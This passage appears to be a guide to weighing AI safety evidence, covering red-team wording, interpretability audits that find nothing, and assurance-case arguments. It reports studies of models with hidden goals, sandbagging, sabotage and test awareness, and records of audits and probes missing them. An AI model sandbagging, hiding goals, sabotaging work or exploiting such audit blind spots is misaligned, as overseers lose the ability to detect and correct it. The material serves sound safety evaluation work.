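| Sent 520 prompts written from a few templates | The same sentence, with the number of templates and a higher limit that allows for them |
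| Ran three separate campaigns without a positive control | "Three campaigns did not find the failure. We do not know how often they would find it." |
| Ran the procedure on a positive control as well | "The procedure found the failure in 12 of 20 runs on the control, and did not find it here." |
| Allowed one attempt per task, with few tools | "The model did not do this in one attempt with these tools." |
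| Found that the model often suspected a test | "The model behaved well in our tests, many of which it suspected were tests." |

The pathogen developer could rewrite its release memo along these lines. Suppose the 2,000 requests came from 80 templates, with the modest agreement between versions assumed earlier, and that the developer ran the positive control. The memo could then read:

> We sent the model 2,000 requests for help making a dangerous pathogen, written from 80 templates, and got no usable answer. Allowing for the similarity between requests, we consider a harm rate above about 0.5% unlikely for requests of this kind. The same procedure got usable help in 12 of 20 runs on a version of the model that we know can give it. We allowed one attempt per request and no outside tools, and we did not check whether the model recognised the test.

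## Judging an interpretability audit that found nothing

The pathogen developer still does not know whether its model behaved well because it recognised the test. An interpretability audit might help, because the auditors also look inside the model. If they find no sign of deception or a hidden goal, the developer will want to report that the model has neither. How strongly the result supports that claim depends on what the auditors looked for, which inputs they used, and how often their tools detect deception or hidden goals when they are present.

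A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. Most interpretability tools read or alter these numbers.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples. To build one for deception, they might record activations while the model plays an honest character and then a dishonest one, and find the direction in which the two sets differ. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or other models name each feature after the text that activates it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of how Anthropic examined its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".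 In steering, auditors add a chosen direction to the activations and check whether the model behaves differently. Two newer tools put activations into words. An activation oracle, introduced in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes them in free-form text. Auditors often combine these tools with searches of the training data and ordinary conversation with the model.

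| Method | What a clean result excludes | What the model could still have |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, on these inputs, that resemble the labelled examples closely enough to cross the threshold | Deception that it represents differently from the examples |
| SAE features | A prominent feature with a suspicious name, on these inputs | A concept that the SAE has no feature for, or that people misnamed |
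| Steering | A change in behaviour when auditors push this far in this direction | A flaw that needs a different direction, layer or prompt |
| Activation oracle or NLA | A recognisable mention of the flaw in the descriptions the auditors read | A flaw that the tool leaves out or describes too vaguely |
| Search of training data | Documents that match the queries and teach the flaw | A flaw that came from rewards in training, or from documents with other wording |
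| Search of behaviour | The flaw appearing in the sampled conversations | A flaw that appears in other situations |

The model could still have the flaw, because each of these results rules out only one kind of trace, on the inputs the auditors examined, and only to the extent that the tool would have detected it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs in an artificial setting where the true features were known, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The figure may be different in a real model, where nobody knows the true features, but it is a reason not to read much into the failure to find a feature for deceiving the developer.

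### Planting a flaw to see who finds it

Researchers measure how often an audit works by planting a flaw in a model, as a positive control, and asking auditors who do not know what it is to find it. The best-known early example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting errors in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this goal. Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its internals and training data found the hidden goal, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

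Three successes out of three do not show that such an audit always works. If each team had a probability *s* of finding the goal, all three would succeed with probability *s*³. Setting this to 5% gives *s* = 0.368, so the 95% lower bound on the sensitivity is only about 37%. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its own model has a similar hidden goal, and an equally good team with the same access finds nothing. At the lower bound, and with no false alarms, the probability becomes

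0.1 × 0.632 / (0.1 × 0.632 + 0.9) = 6.6%.

The lower bound is pessimistic. Someone who began by thinking every sensitivity from 0% to 100% equally likely would now expect the audit to work 80% of the time, which would reduce the 10% to 2.2%. The two estimates differ threefold because only three teams have done the exercise.

The game also doesn't test interpretability alone, since the winning teams could search the training data too. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game, and interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agents.

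### Detection rates for different flaws and tools

Testing auditors on a model with one planted goal can't show whether they would find a different kind of flaw. To study this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret political loyalty, by training some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each examination with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

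The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. No interpretability tool did as well. SAEs helped little overall, and steering models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often reported faults they did not have.

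The planting method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group (documents and the weaker training against confession) but in only 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and the stronger training). Interpretability tools raised success on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

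The next table converts these rates into the probability that a similar flaw remains after a clean audit, assuming a 10% probability before the audit and no false alarms.

| Audit | Detection rate | Chance that a similar flaw remains |
|---|---|---|
| Three full-access teams, lower bound | 37% | 6.6% |
| One Anthropic agent | 13% | 8.8% |
| Many Anthropic agents combined | 42% | 6.1% |
| AuditBench, conversation only | 35.5% | 6.7% |
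| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| AuditBench, easiest group of models | 51.3% | 5.1% |
| AuditBench, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 8.0% |

The AuditBench rows reflect an easier task than auditing a new model. The investigator knew there was something to find, and it never had to decide which of its ten guesses was right. An auditor with ten suspicions about a new model has to work out which of them, if any, are true.

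Averages also hide large differences between flaws. With conversation alone, the investigator recognised a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. Adding summaries from Petri, an automated tester that holds long conversations with a model, lowered the first figure to 37 and raised the second to 41. Interpretability tools were similarly uneven. On one group of models with a bias against AI regulation, SAEs raised the investigator's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, and activation oracles to 14. On models that favoured a particular group of users, no interpretability tool helped.

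An audit can find nothing even when the evidence is in its own data. SAE features pointed fairly directly at models that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit, which in this case searched behaviour. The test used two harmless models and three trained to sabotage the company's work openly. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, but the automated auditor's own report and scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the flags were lost when it summarised about 2,100 conversations. Anyone relying on an automated audit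 should therefore ask whether a person read the most suspicious transcripts.

### When auditors clear the wrong model

The calculations so far assume that auditors never flag a sound model. False alarms make a clean result weaker evidence, as they do in red teaming. With a sensitivity of *s* and a false-alarm rate of *f*, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). If an audit catches 60% of flawed models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers a 10% probability that the model is flawed to 4.3%. If the audit also flags half of all sound models, the probability falls only to 8.2%.

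False alarms can be very common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted flaw. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded only 8% of the time that there was no hidden flaw. It usually reported a vague aim of keeping users engaged, which the model seems to have made up. Under two other prompts, the auditor was right about half the time.

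UK AISI ran an auditing game that included harmless models on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared three harmless models and two that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on a test than they could. The team gave some of the models odd habits to mislead the auditors. The auditing team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running deception probes. It accused all three harmless models and one sandbagger. The team said in its report that it was confident the other sandbagger, Cedar, was "the only model that should be deployed".

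In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the auditors caught Cedar by showing it a single correct answer to a test question and watching its scores jump. But they cleared a harmless model and the sandbagger they had accused in the first phase. Two of the team's three clearances across both phases went to sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues stress that one team and five models are too few to establish an error rate. The audit does show that skilled auditors can work for 240 hours and still issue a clearance that should not count as evidence.

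Interpretability did better in the game than the verdicts suggest. The deception probes' scores were clearly higher for Cedar across many tests. The auditors noticed, but the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and nobody knew how far to trust them. The probes did not work on the other sandbagger. The auditors discovered this when they told the model to do badly and the probe's score did not rise, so they disregarded the result. Without that check, they might have taken a low score as a sign of honesty. Anyone who reports a clean probe result should be able to describe a similar check on the same model.

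### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

All these detection rates come from tests on flaws that researchers planted. If planted flaws are easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, the rates overestimate how often audits find flaws in practice.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models by several training methods. They adjusted the training so that each version of a quirk appeared about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time in models that had learned it directly, 16% in models that had learned it from another model's answers, and 11% in models that had it blended into their original training, which is probably closer to how a natural flaw would arise. On the earlier calculation, a clean audit would reduce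 a 10% suspicion to 6.1% at the 41% detection rate and to 9.0% at the 11% rate.

The best results in that study also depended on comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which a developer auditing a new frontier model often doesn't have. But the models were tiny by current standards, and a preference for Italian food may leave different traces from a plan to deceive someone.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected thousands of odd responses and tested their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma model misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked another AI model to predict whether an edit would change a response, with or without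 an interpretability tool. SAEs, activation oracles and NLAs had all helped auditors find planted flaws, but none improved the predictions here.

Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A planted flaw often shows up in the activations as a topic that isn't in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. The tools' output tended to include both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. For edits that changed the behaviour, NLA descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

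This experiment tested whether tools can explain behaviour that people have already noticed, not whether they can find a hidden goal. A goal that a model carried from one conversation to the next might well show up as an out-of-place topic, as planted goals do. The researchers also had to exclude steering, because intervening on the model is close to running the experiment whose result the AI was supposed to predict.

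Some planted flaws may instead be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that the models they trained to sandbag learned directly when to underperform, whereas a model that sandbagged without such training might have to reason about when to do it, and auditors could catch that reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes criteria for making planted flaws realistic and finds that they correlate with how easily auditors can detect the flaws, though it does not show that realism causes the difference. For now, a developer should probably treat the published detection rates as optimistic for accidental flaws, without assuming any particular size of error.

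### The dispute over interpretability as safety evidence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that looking inside a model might let testers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its safeguards, and establish what dangerous knowledge it has. Testers working from outside can discover a jailbreak only by coming across it. If he is right, interpretability would give them a reason to think their search had covered everything, which red teaming cannot do.

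Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, does not expect current research, on interpretability or anything else, to produce highly reliable ways of judging whether a superintelligent system is safe (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one layer of defence among several, but suggests that people see the flaws in outside testing clearly and then fail to hold interpretability to the same standard.

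Nanda's own team had produced some of the evidence. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests when users tried unfamiliar jailbreaks. The SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, and the team cut back its basic research on them. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on that work, reports that features that seem easy to interpret often fail to activate on text where they should. This problem matters especially for audits that find nothing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simpler methods matched SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising.

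These results count against SAEs more than against interpretability in general, because probes read activations too. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that probes are simple and boring but work. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that by December 2025 the team had given up trying to understand models completely and preferred methods it could test on current ones.

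Supporters of interpretability can cite cases in which it helped explain a model's behaviour. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) followed this lead to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in this and three other published cases, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA helped, but the researchers might have found the same lead with less effort by asking a language model.

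Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate leads from clean results. An unreliable tool can still supply a useful lead, because someone can check it, as Anthropic's researchers did by looking at the training data. We have no comparable way to check a clean result, so it is only as good as the tool's sensitivity. Nanda seems right about clean results on present evidence, since the published detection rates are far below what "reliable" would require, and they come from planted flaws.

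Using several methods helps if they miss different things. Suppose two audits each catch half of all flawed models and raise no false alarms. One clean result lowers a 10% probability that a model is flawed to 5.3%. A second lowers it to 2.7% if the audits' misses are independent, but leaves it at 5.3% if they miss the same models. Two tools that read the same activations could easily miss the same flaws, so a developer who relies on a combination should test all the methods on the same planted flaws and report how many flaws every method missed.

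### How system cards word their findings

Developers usually publish these findings in a system card, a document that describes a new model and its safety tests. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and adds that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". "Indicate" is suitably cautious, but "aware" may be too strong. If the evidence is that features associated with rule-breaking were active, a mention of a rule in the conversation might have activated them, whether or not the model was judging its own conduct. A safer wording, though harder to read, would be "Representations that we associate with rule-breaking were active during these actions".

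The card for Claude Mythos Preview contains something closer to a null result. According to the summary in *Section 4a*, Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but thought some risk remained, so it didn't treat "not found" as "absent". Karvonen and colleagues, who discuss the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, also observe that Anthropic hedges most of its interpretability examples. A few cards from one company can't represent the industry, but in these cards Anthropic mostly words clean results no more strongly than the evidence supports.

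A reader can judge how much weight to give a result from a detection rate, but not from hedging. For example, a developer might write (the figures here are invented): "Our probe flagged four of six models that we had trained to deceive, and one of ten sound ones. It did not flag this model on 2,000 transcripts. We do not know how well it detects deception that arises by accident." A reader who took those rates at face value, and had put the chance of similar deception at 10%, should lower it to about 4%.

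For some questions, nobody can supply such a rate yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for cases in which a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, and they acknowledge that they cannot observe what the model believes. The NLA outputs indicated suspicion more often on tests than on real conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that NLAs detect some unspoken suspicion, but it does not show how much they miss. A developer whose NLA indicates no suspicion therefore still can't conclude that the model took the test for real use.

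## Building the argument so that the remaining doubts show

The pathogen developer now has a list of hazards, a red-team result with a known detection rate and perhaps an interpretability audit. It still has to explain how these support the conclusion "safe to release". A release memo may state that conclusion right after the evidence without explaining the connection. Engineers in other fields often draw the argument as a diagram, which lets a reviewer point to the exact step they doubt.

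In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and colleagues developed at the University of York, rectangles hold claims and circles hold evidence. Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it, and a small diamond marks a claim that still needs work. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) produces a similar tree, but adds a node between a claim and its support, where the author explains why the support is enough.

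### The step that nobody wrote down

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, start from a very small GSN diagram. The top claim is that the system is safe. Below it are two claims, each with its own evidence, that the developers have eliminated hazard A and hazard B. Only arrows connect these claims to the top one. Goodenough and colleagues state the missing inference rule as something like "If all hazards have been eliminated, a system is safe."

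That rule is nearly true by definition, but the diagram shows only that A and B, the hazards somebody identified, are gone. The rule "if all *identified* hazards have been eliminated, the system is safe" fits this evidence, but it fails whenever the list is incomplete. A reader can easily confuse the two rules, thinking of all hazards when judging the rule and of the identified ones when judging the evidence. Every box in the diagram can then be correct even though an arrow is wrong, and the arrow has no wording for the reader to disagree with.

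Goodenough's slides *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015) give an example that rules out only one kind of error. An engineer claims that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses because static analysis, an automated check of the code without running it, found no errors. Even if the analysis caught every error it can detect, the system could still fail because of bad timing, a confusing screen or a mistaken specification. Once the engineer writes out the rule behind this claim ("if there are no statically detectable coding errors, the system is acceptably reliable"), few people would accept it.

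### Three kinds of doubt

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein call their remedy eliminative argumentation. An author lists the reasons for doubting a claim and tries to remove them, and confidence in the claim grows only as doubts are removed. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 criticised scientists for simply piling up favourable instances. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later formalised it. On this view, a successful test matters only if it removes a particular doubt.

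A reason for doubt is called a defeater, and there are three kinds. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate them with the argument that Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is a British citizen.

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the conclusion is false.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. If Harry was really born in London, the premise is false, although he may still be British.
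- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. If Harry's parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda, being born there does not make him British, though he may have become British in some other way.

In the pathogen example, if a user gets a working protocol from the model, that rebuts the claim that it gives no such help. If the red team tested last month's version by mistake, that undermines the evidence. If the model recognised the test, that undercuts the step from the evidence to the claim. The model did refuse 2,000 requests, but those refusals are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Someone who treats the elimination of one failure mode as evidence of overall safety has overlooked an undercutting defeater, which is that the system may be unsafe for another reason.

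### A keypad with two open doubts

In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply the method to a medical device whose users enter settings on a keypad. The broad claim is that the makers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad's design. Three design faults could rebut this claim. The keypad might let users press two keys at once, it might have a marking that users read in different ways, or it might register one press twice. The paper develops only the fault with the markings. The makers claim the markings are unambiguous because a design review found no ambiguities and the usage logs show no errors of this kind.

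| Evidence | Reason for doubt | Kind | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | The reviewers saw a different version of the design | Undermining | Eliminated |
| Design review | The review process was poor | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| Usage logs | The logs were inaccurate | Undermining | Eliminated |
| Usage logs | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Undercutting | Eliminated |
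| Usage logs | The users were not typical | Undercutting | Open |
| Usage logs | The conditions of use were not typical | Undercutting | Open |

The makers have eliminated four of the six doubts, or 4|6 in the paper's notation. The remaining two are that an experienced nurse may never misread a key that confuses a newcomer, and that a marking clear in a bright test room may not be clear on a dark ward. Each doubt also shows what kind of trial could remove it.

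The score of 4|6 applies only to the narrow claim about markings. The broad claim also depends on the rule that if the makers have dealt with all the *identified* design faults, they have dealt with the errors the design causes. Goodenough and colleagues attach an undercutting defeater to that rule, which is that somebody may have missed a design fault. If nobody had yet worked on that doubt or on the ones about double presses and repeated signals, the broad claim would score 4|9. The possible gap in the list now has its own box in the diagram, but a reader who saw only the part about markings would still miss it.

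### What is wrong with counting doubts

A score such as 4|6 means that four of six doubts have been eliminated, not that the probability of safety is 67%. Goodenough and colleagues describe a program with four blocks of code, each with one chance in 1,000 of containing a glaring error. Before any testing, the chance that the program has no such error is already 99.6%. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises it to 99.9%, while the score goes from 0|4 to 3|4. They prefer the score because it shows clearly what the test achieved. It does, but anyone who read 3|4 as a 75% chance that the program has no such error would be far too worried about it.

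The score also depends on how someone divides up the argument. The same program has only two routes through it, and the test follows one, so an argument about routes scores 1|2 on the same evidence. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that doubts are not all equally likely. An author could improve the score from 4|6 to 13|15 by splitting one of the eliminated keypad doubts into ten, without learning anything. A careless team that lists two easy doubts and removes both reaches 2|2, which the method calls total confidence, while a careful team that adds a seventh doubt to its six drops to 4|7. Comparing arguments by score can therefore encourage people to treat the removal of a few doubts as evidence of overall safety, which is the mistake the score was meant to expose.

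Cohen intended the notation as a rank, not a count, as Graydon (2016) explains in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*. Researchers rank the circumstances that might falsify a theory, most important first, and each test includes everything in the tests before it. A score of *i*|*n* means that the theory survived up to test *i*. Cohen's example is Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put food on a blue card to see whether bees would return to it, and also varied things such as its shape and smell in case those explained their behaviour. The rank goes up only when the theory holds in a new kind of circumstance, so repeating an old test cannot raise it. Cohen considered and rejected counting tests, partly because one test can matter more than several others. Graydon recommends that safety researchers give their count another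 name.

Under Cohen's version, another 2,000 red-teaming requests like the old ones would not raise a model's rank, but requests in Welsh or from a tester with laboratory software might.

Goodenough and colleagues have a reply to most of this. They care less about the total number of doubts than about the ones that remain, because people can look at those and decide whether they deserve more work. This seems the right way to use the method, and it makes the number unnecessary, since a hospital learns more from "we have not tried it with typical users or in typical conditions" than from 4|6. The reply doesn't deal with doubts that nobody listed, which cannot appear among the remaining ones. A permanent entry for unlisted failures helps here, and would rightly prevent any safety argument from reaching a perfect score.

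### Assurance 2.0 and the electric light

Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed from CAE, begins with the reasons for thinking that a claim is true. Authors may use only five kinds of step, such as splitting a claim into parts or replacing a vague claim with a precise one. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) ask that the lower claims logically guarantee the one above wherever possible. "Hazards A and B are gone" does not guarantee "the system is safe", so the author has to attach an extra premise to the step, called a side-claim. Here the side-claim would be that A and B are the only hazards and that the argument also covers the two in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby are this strict because any step that only makes its conclusion likely contains an "anonymous doubt", which they want authors to name.

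A side-claim needs its own support. For a hazard list, Bloomfield and Rushby would cite evidence that a competent team carried out the analysis using accepted practice. They also want specialists to work out which checks are enough for a given kind of system. In their example, a father must decide whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. He could check that Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a good reputation and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse. Whether those four checks are enough is a question about young drivers in general, which accident research can help answer. AI developers have little research of that kind. And "a competent team followed accepted practice" is a weaker statement than "the list is complete", so the side-claim makes the remaining doubt visible but does not remove it.

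*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with a newly installed electric light. The argument for "the light is OK" is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK, with a side-claim that nothing else needs checking. A reviewer challenges the side-claim because all three parts might work today and fail soon. The investigators start with the bulb, a long-life LED that will not wear out soon. Nobody has yet checked how long the switch and the wiring will last.

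Clarissa, the software that supports the method, marks every claim as true, false or unsupported. "The bulb will soon wear out" becomes false. The reviewer's objection stays unsupported, because the switch or the wiring could still fail. An unrefuted objection makes the side-claim unsupported, which makes "the light is OK" unsupported too. The investigators have correctly eliminated a failure mode, but the verdict on the light has not changed.

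The investigators dealt with the bulb by using an exact defeater, which states the precise opposite of the claim it attacks. "The bulb has a long life" is the opposite of "the bulb will soon wear out", so establishing one refutes the other. Most doubts, however, are what the report calls exploratory. "You have overlooked something" is not the opposite of "the light is OK", so refuting it leaves the original argument unchanged.

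An author can also write the whole case this way, by placing the exact defeater "the light is faulty" under the top claim and then refuting it. One bad part is enough to make the light faulty, so the author has to clear every part:

not (bad bulb or bad switch or bad wiring) = good bulb and good switch and good wiring.

Even showing that all three parts are good is not enough if the light could be faulty in a fourth way, such as the house having no power. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that inferring from the three good parts that the light is fine would be denying the antecedent. Clarissa therefore does not automatically mark a claim false when all the claims beneath it are false. A person has to argue that the list of possible faults is complete.

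### Arguing for safety or against danger

Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive argument, with defeaters used to challenge it along the way. They quote a colleague, Shankar, who says that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". A positive argument gives reasons why the system should be safe, which an author could fail to do even after refuting fifty doubts. It is also easier on the evaluators, who should not have to repeat the developers' work.

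People who prefer eliminative arguments worry more about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that one is right. Developers who have to refute "the system is unsafe" must at least think about how it could be true. Evaluators may also want to see which doubts the developers considered. Clarissa can keep refuted doubts in the file and show or hide them.

Choosing between a positive and an eliminative argument matters less for completeness than it might seem, because an author can leave out a necessary premise in either. A positive argument needs the premise that its parts are all the parts that matter, and an eliminative argument needs the premise that its list covers every way to fail.

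Positive arguments face a further difficulty with AI because they need reasons that come from the design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to find such reasons for systems that use machine learning, which lack the structure that would supply them. They propose instead placing such a component inside a larger system that needs to rely on it little or not at all. That suggests using a positive argument for the human-designed safeguards around a model and an eliminative argument for the model itself. Doing so would also partly address the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers infer safety from having found nothing wrong.

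Doubts can also be missing from the final verdict. Suppose engineers design a system to survive two simultaneous faults. Three might still occur, but if the engineers judge this unlikely enough, they can accept it as a residual risk and record why. Clarissa then treats the doubt as false, so the top claim can be marked true with several accepted risks underneath it. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that these decisions be conscious and recorded in the case. A reader who sees only the verdict should therefore ask for the list of accepted risks.

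### An inability argument about hacking

An inability argument is that an AI system is safe because it is not capable of causing the harm, while a control argument is that safeguards will prevent the harm even if the system could cause it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for an inability argument about hacking. The template's top claim, that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, rests on two others: that the system would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

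Nobody can test a model for an attack that no one has invented. The template therefore relies on noticing new attacks after release, so this part of an inability argument depends on a control. In Barrett and colleagues' version, the company commits to taking the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack. This commitment depends on monitoring that spots the attack in time, a revision of the safety case, and an emergency procedure that works. The case also includes a side-claim that these follow one another without delay. One of the listed defeaters is that staff may not follow the emergency procedure under pressure, even though it worked in a test.

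They then tried to calculate a probability for the seven-day claim, using invented probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for its three parts. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the side-claims gave about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, gave zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven numbers in this small fragment would have to be about 99.3%. A complete safety case is much larger, and with 100 components at 99.3% the product would be only about 50%.

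These totals depend heavily on the assumption that the parts fail independently. The three invented figures multiply to 43%, but the true value could be anywhere from 30%, if no two parts ever fail together, to 60%, if the stronger parts fail only when the weakest does. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve earlier methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and found that they can give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby think their method avoids many of these problems because they apply it only to arguments that have already passed a logical check. They still recommend the totals mainly for comparing parts of a case and deciding where more work would help, and the totals don't seem reliable enough for more than that.

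Barrett and colleagues also give developers a checklist of possible defeaters. Developers use it to check whether they have added "completeness claims" wherever a step assumes that they identified every relevant case, and whether they have acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable. Under Assurance 2.0, they also have to assess the risk from any doubt that remains. The paper does not resolve how they can do this when the doubt is about whether monitoring would catch a new kind of attack, because they would have to estimate the harm from something that nobody can yet describe.

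The paper leaves open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. This seems to depend on whether the reviewer had already allowed for the doubt. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident in a claim, then thinks of a problem they had not allowed for at all and gives it a 10% chance. Their confidence falls to 72%, and it returns to 80% when someone rules the problem out. If another reviewer is also 80% confident but had already set aside 10% for that problem, ruling it out raises their confidence to 89%. Reviewers who set aside a realistic probability for failures they haven't listed will more often see their confidence rise above its original level.

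### Eighteen doubts about a coding agent

The worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* shows what an AI argument looks like with its doubts left in. RobotCorp, the paper's fictional company, wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people, and the danger is that the agent might scheme. The company's draft safety case borrows Google DeepMind's inability argument but relies mainly on controls, such as monitoring the code. A table lists 18 defeaters, each with its state and severity. These are five of them:

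| Doubt | State | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent might act faster than its overseers can respond | Unresolved | High |
| Four properties that are supposed to be sufficient together might share a weakness | Open | High |
| The claims about the agent's stealth and its awareness of its situation rest on the same kind of test | Open | High |
| Nobody has derived the target of 1 in 10,000 in the top claim | Open | Moderate |
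| Using the agent might change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee | Open | High |

On a simple count, this case scores 1|18 at best. RobotCorp has dealt with one defeater by replacing the part of the argument it attacked, and the other 17 remain unresolved. According to the paper, open defeaters show where a case needs more evidence or better reasoning, and shouldn't be treated as a sign that it will fail. Eleven of the 18 concern the borrowed inability argument, which its authors plan to delete. Deleting it would change the score to 1|7 without making the agent any safer, which is another reason to read the list of defeaters instead of the score.

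The doubt about employees' behaviour challenges a catch-all side-claim that RobotCorp has identified all the residual risks. The table rates this doubt high and lists it as one that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve. Few release documents contain an entry this frank, though frankness is easier here because RobotCorp is fictional.

The same paper casts doubt on the future of inability arguments for the most capable systems, citing the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also argues that Google DeepMind's case was really a control argument, because the case assumed Google's internal oversight. A customer such as RobotCorp gets the model but not that oversight. When ruling out a failure mode depends on safeguards, the argument doesn't apply in a setting without them, so the diagram should show the safeguards as part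 of the argument.

### Mapping the biological weapons claim

We can now map the argument "we ruled out help with biological weapons, so the model is safe to release" in the same way. The red-team test is the one described in the pathogen developer's rewritten memo. Suppose also that biologists have reread all the answers and that the developer has checked that it tested the version it plans to release.

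| Part of the map | Content | State |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | For six months after release, the chance that this version, in our chat service, contributes to an event that kills ten or more people is below 1 in 1,000 | Unsupported |
| Rule | If the model does not help with biological weapons, the top claim is true | Two open doubts |
| Undercutting doubt | Unless it has another failure on our list, such as writing effective malicious software | Open: nobody has tested for it |
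| Undercutting doubt | Unless it has a serious failure that nobody has listed | Open: tests for listed failures cannot remove it |
| Lower claim | The model will not give users usable help with a biological weapon | Unsupported |
| Rule | If the red team got no usable help, users will get none | Three open doubts |
| Undercutting doubt | Unless the test missed a failure that was there | Open: it missed the failure in 8 of 20 runs on the control |
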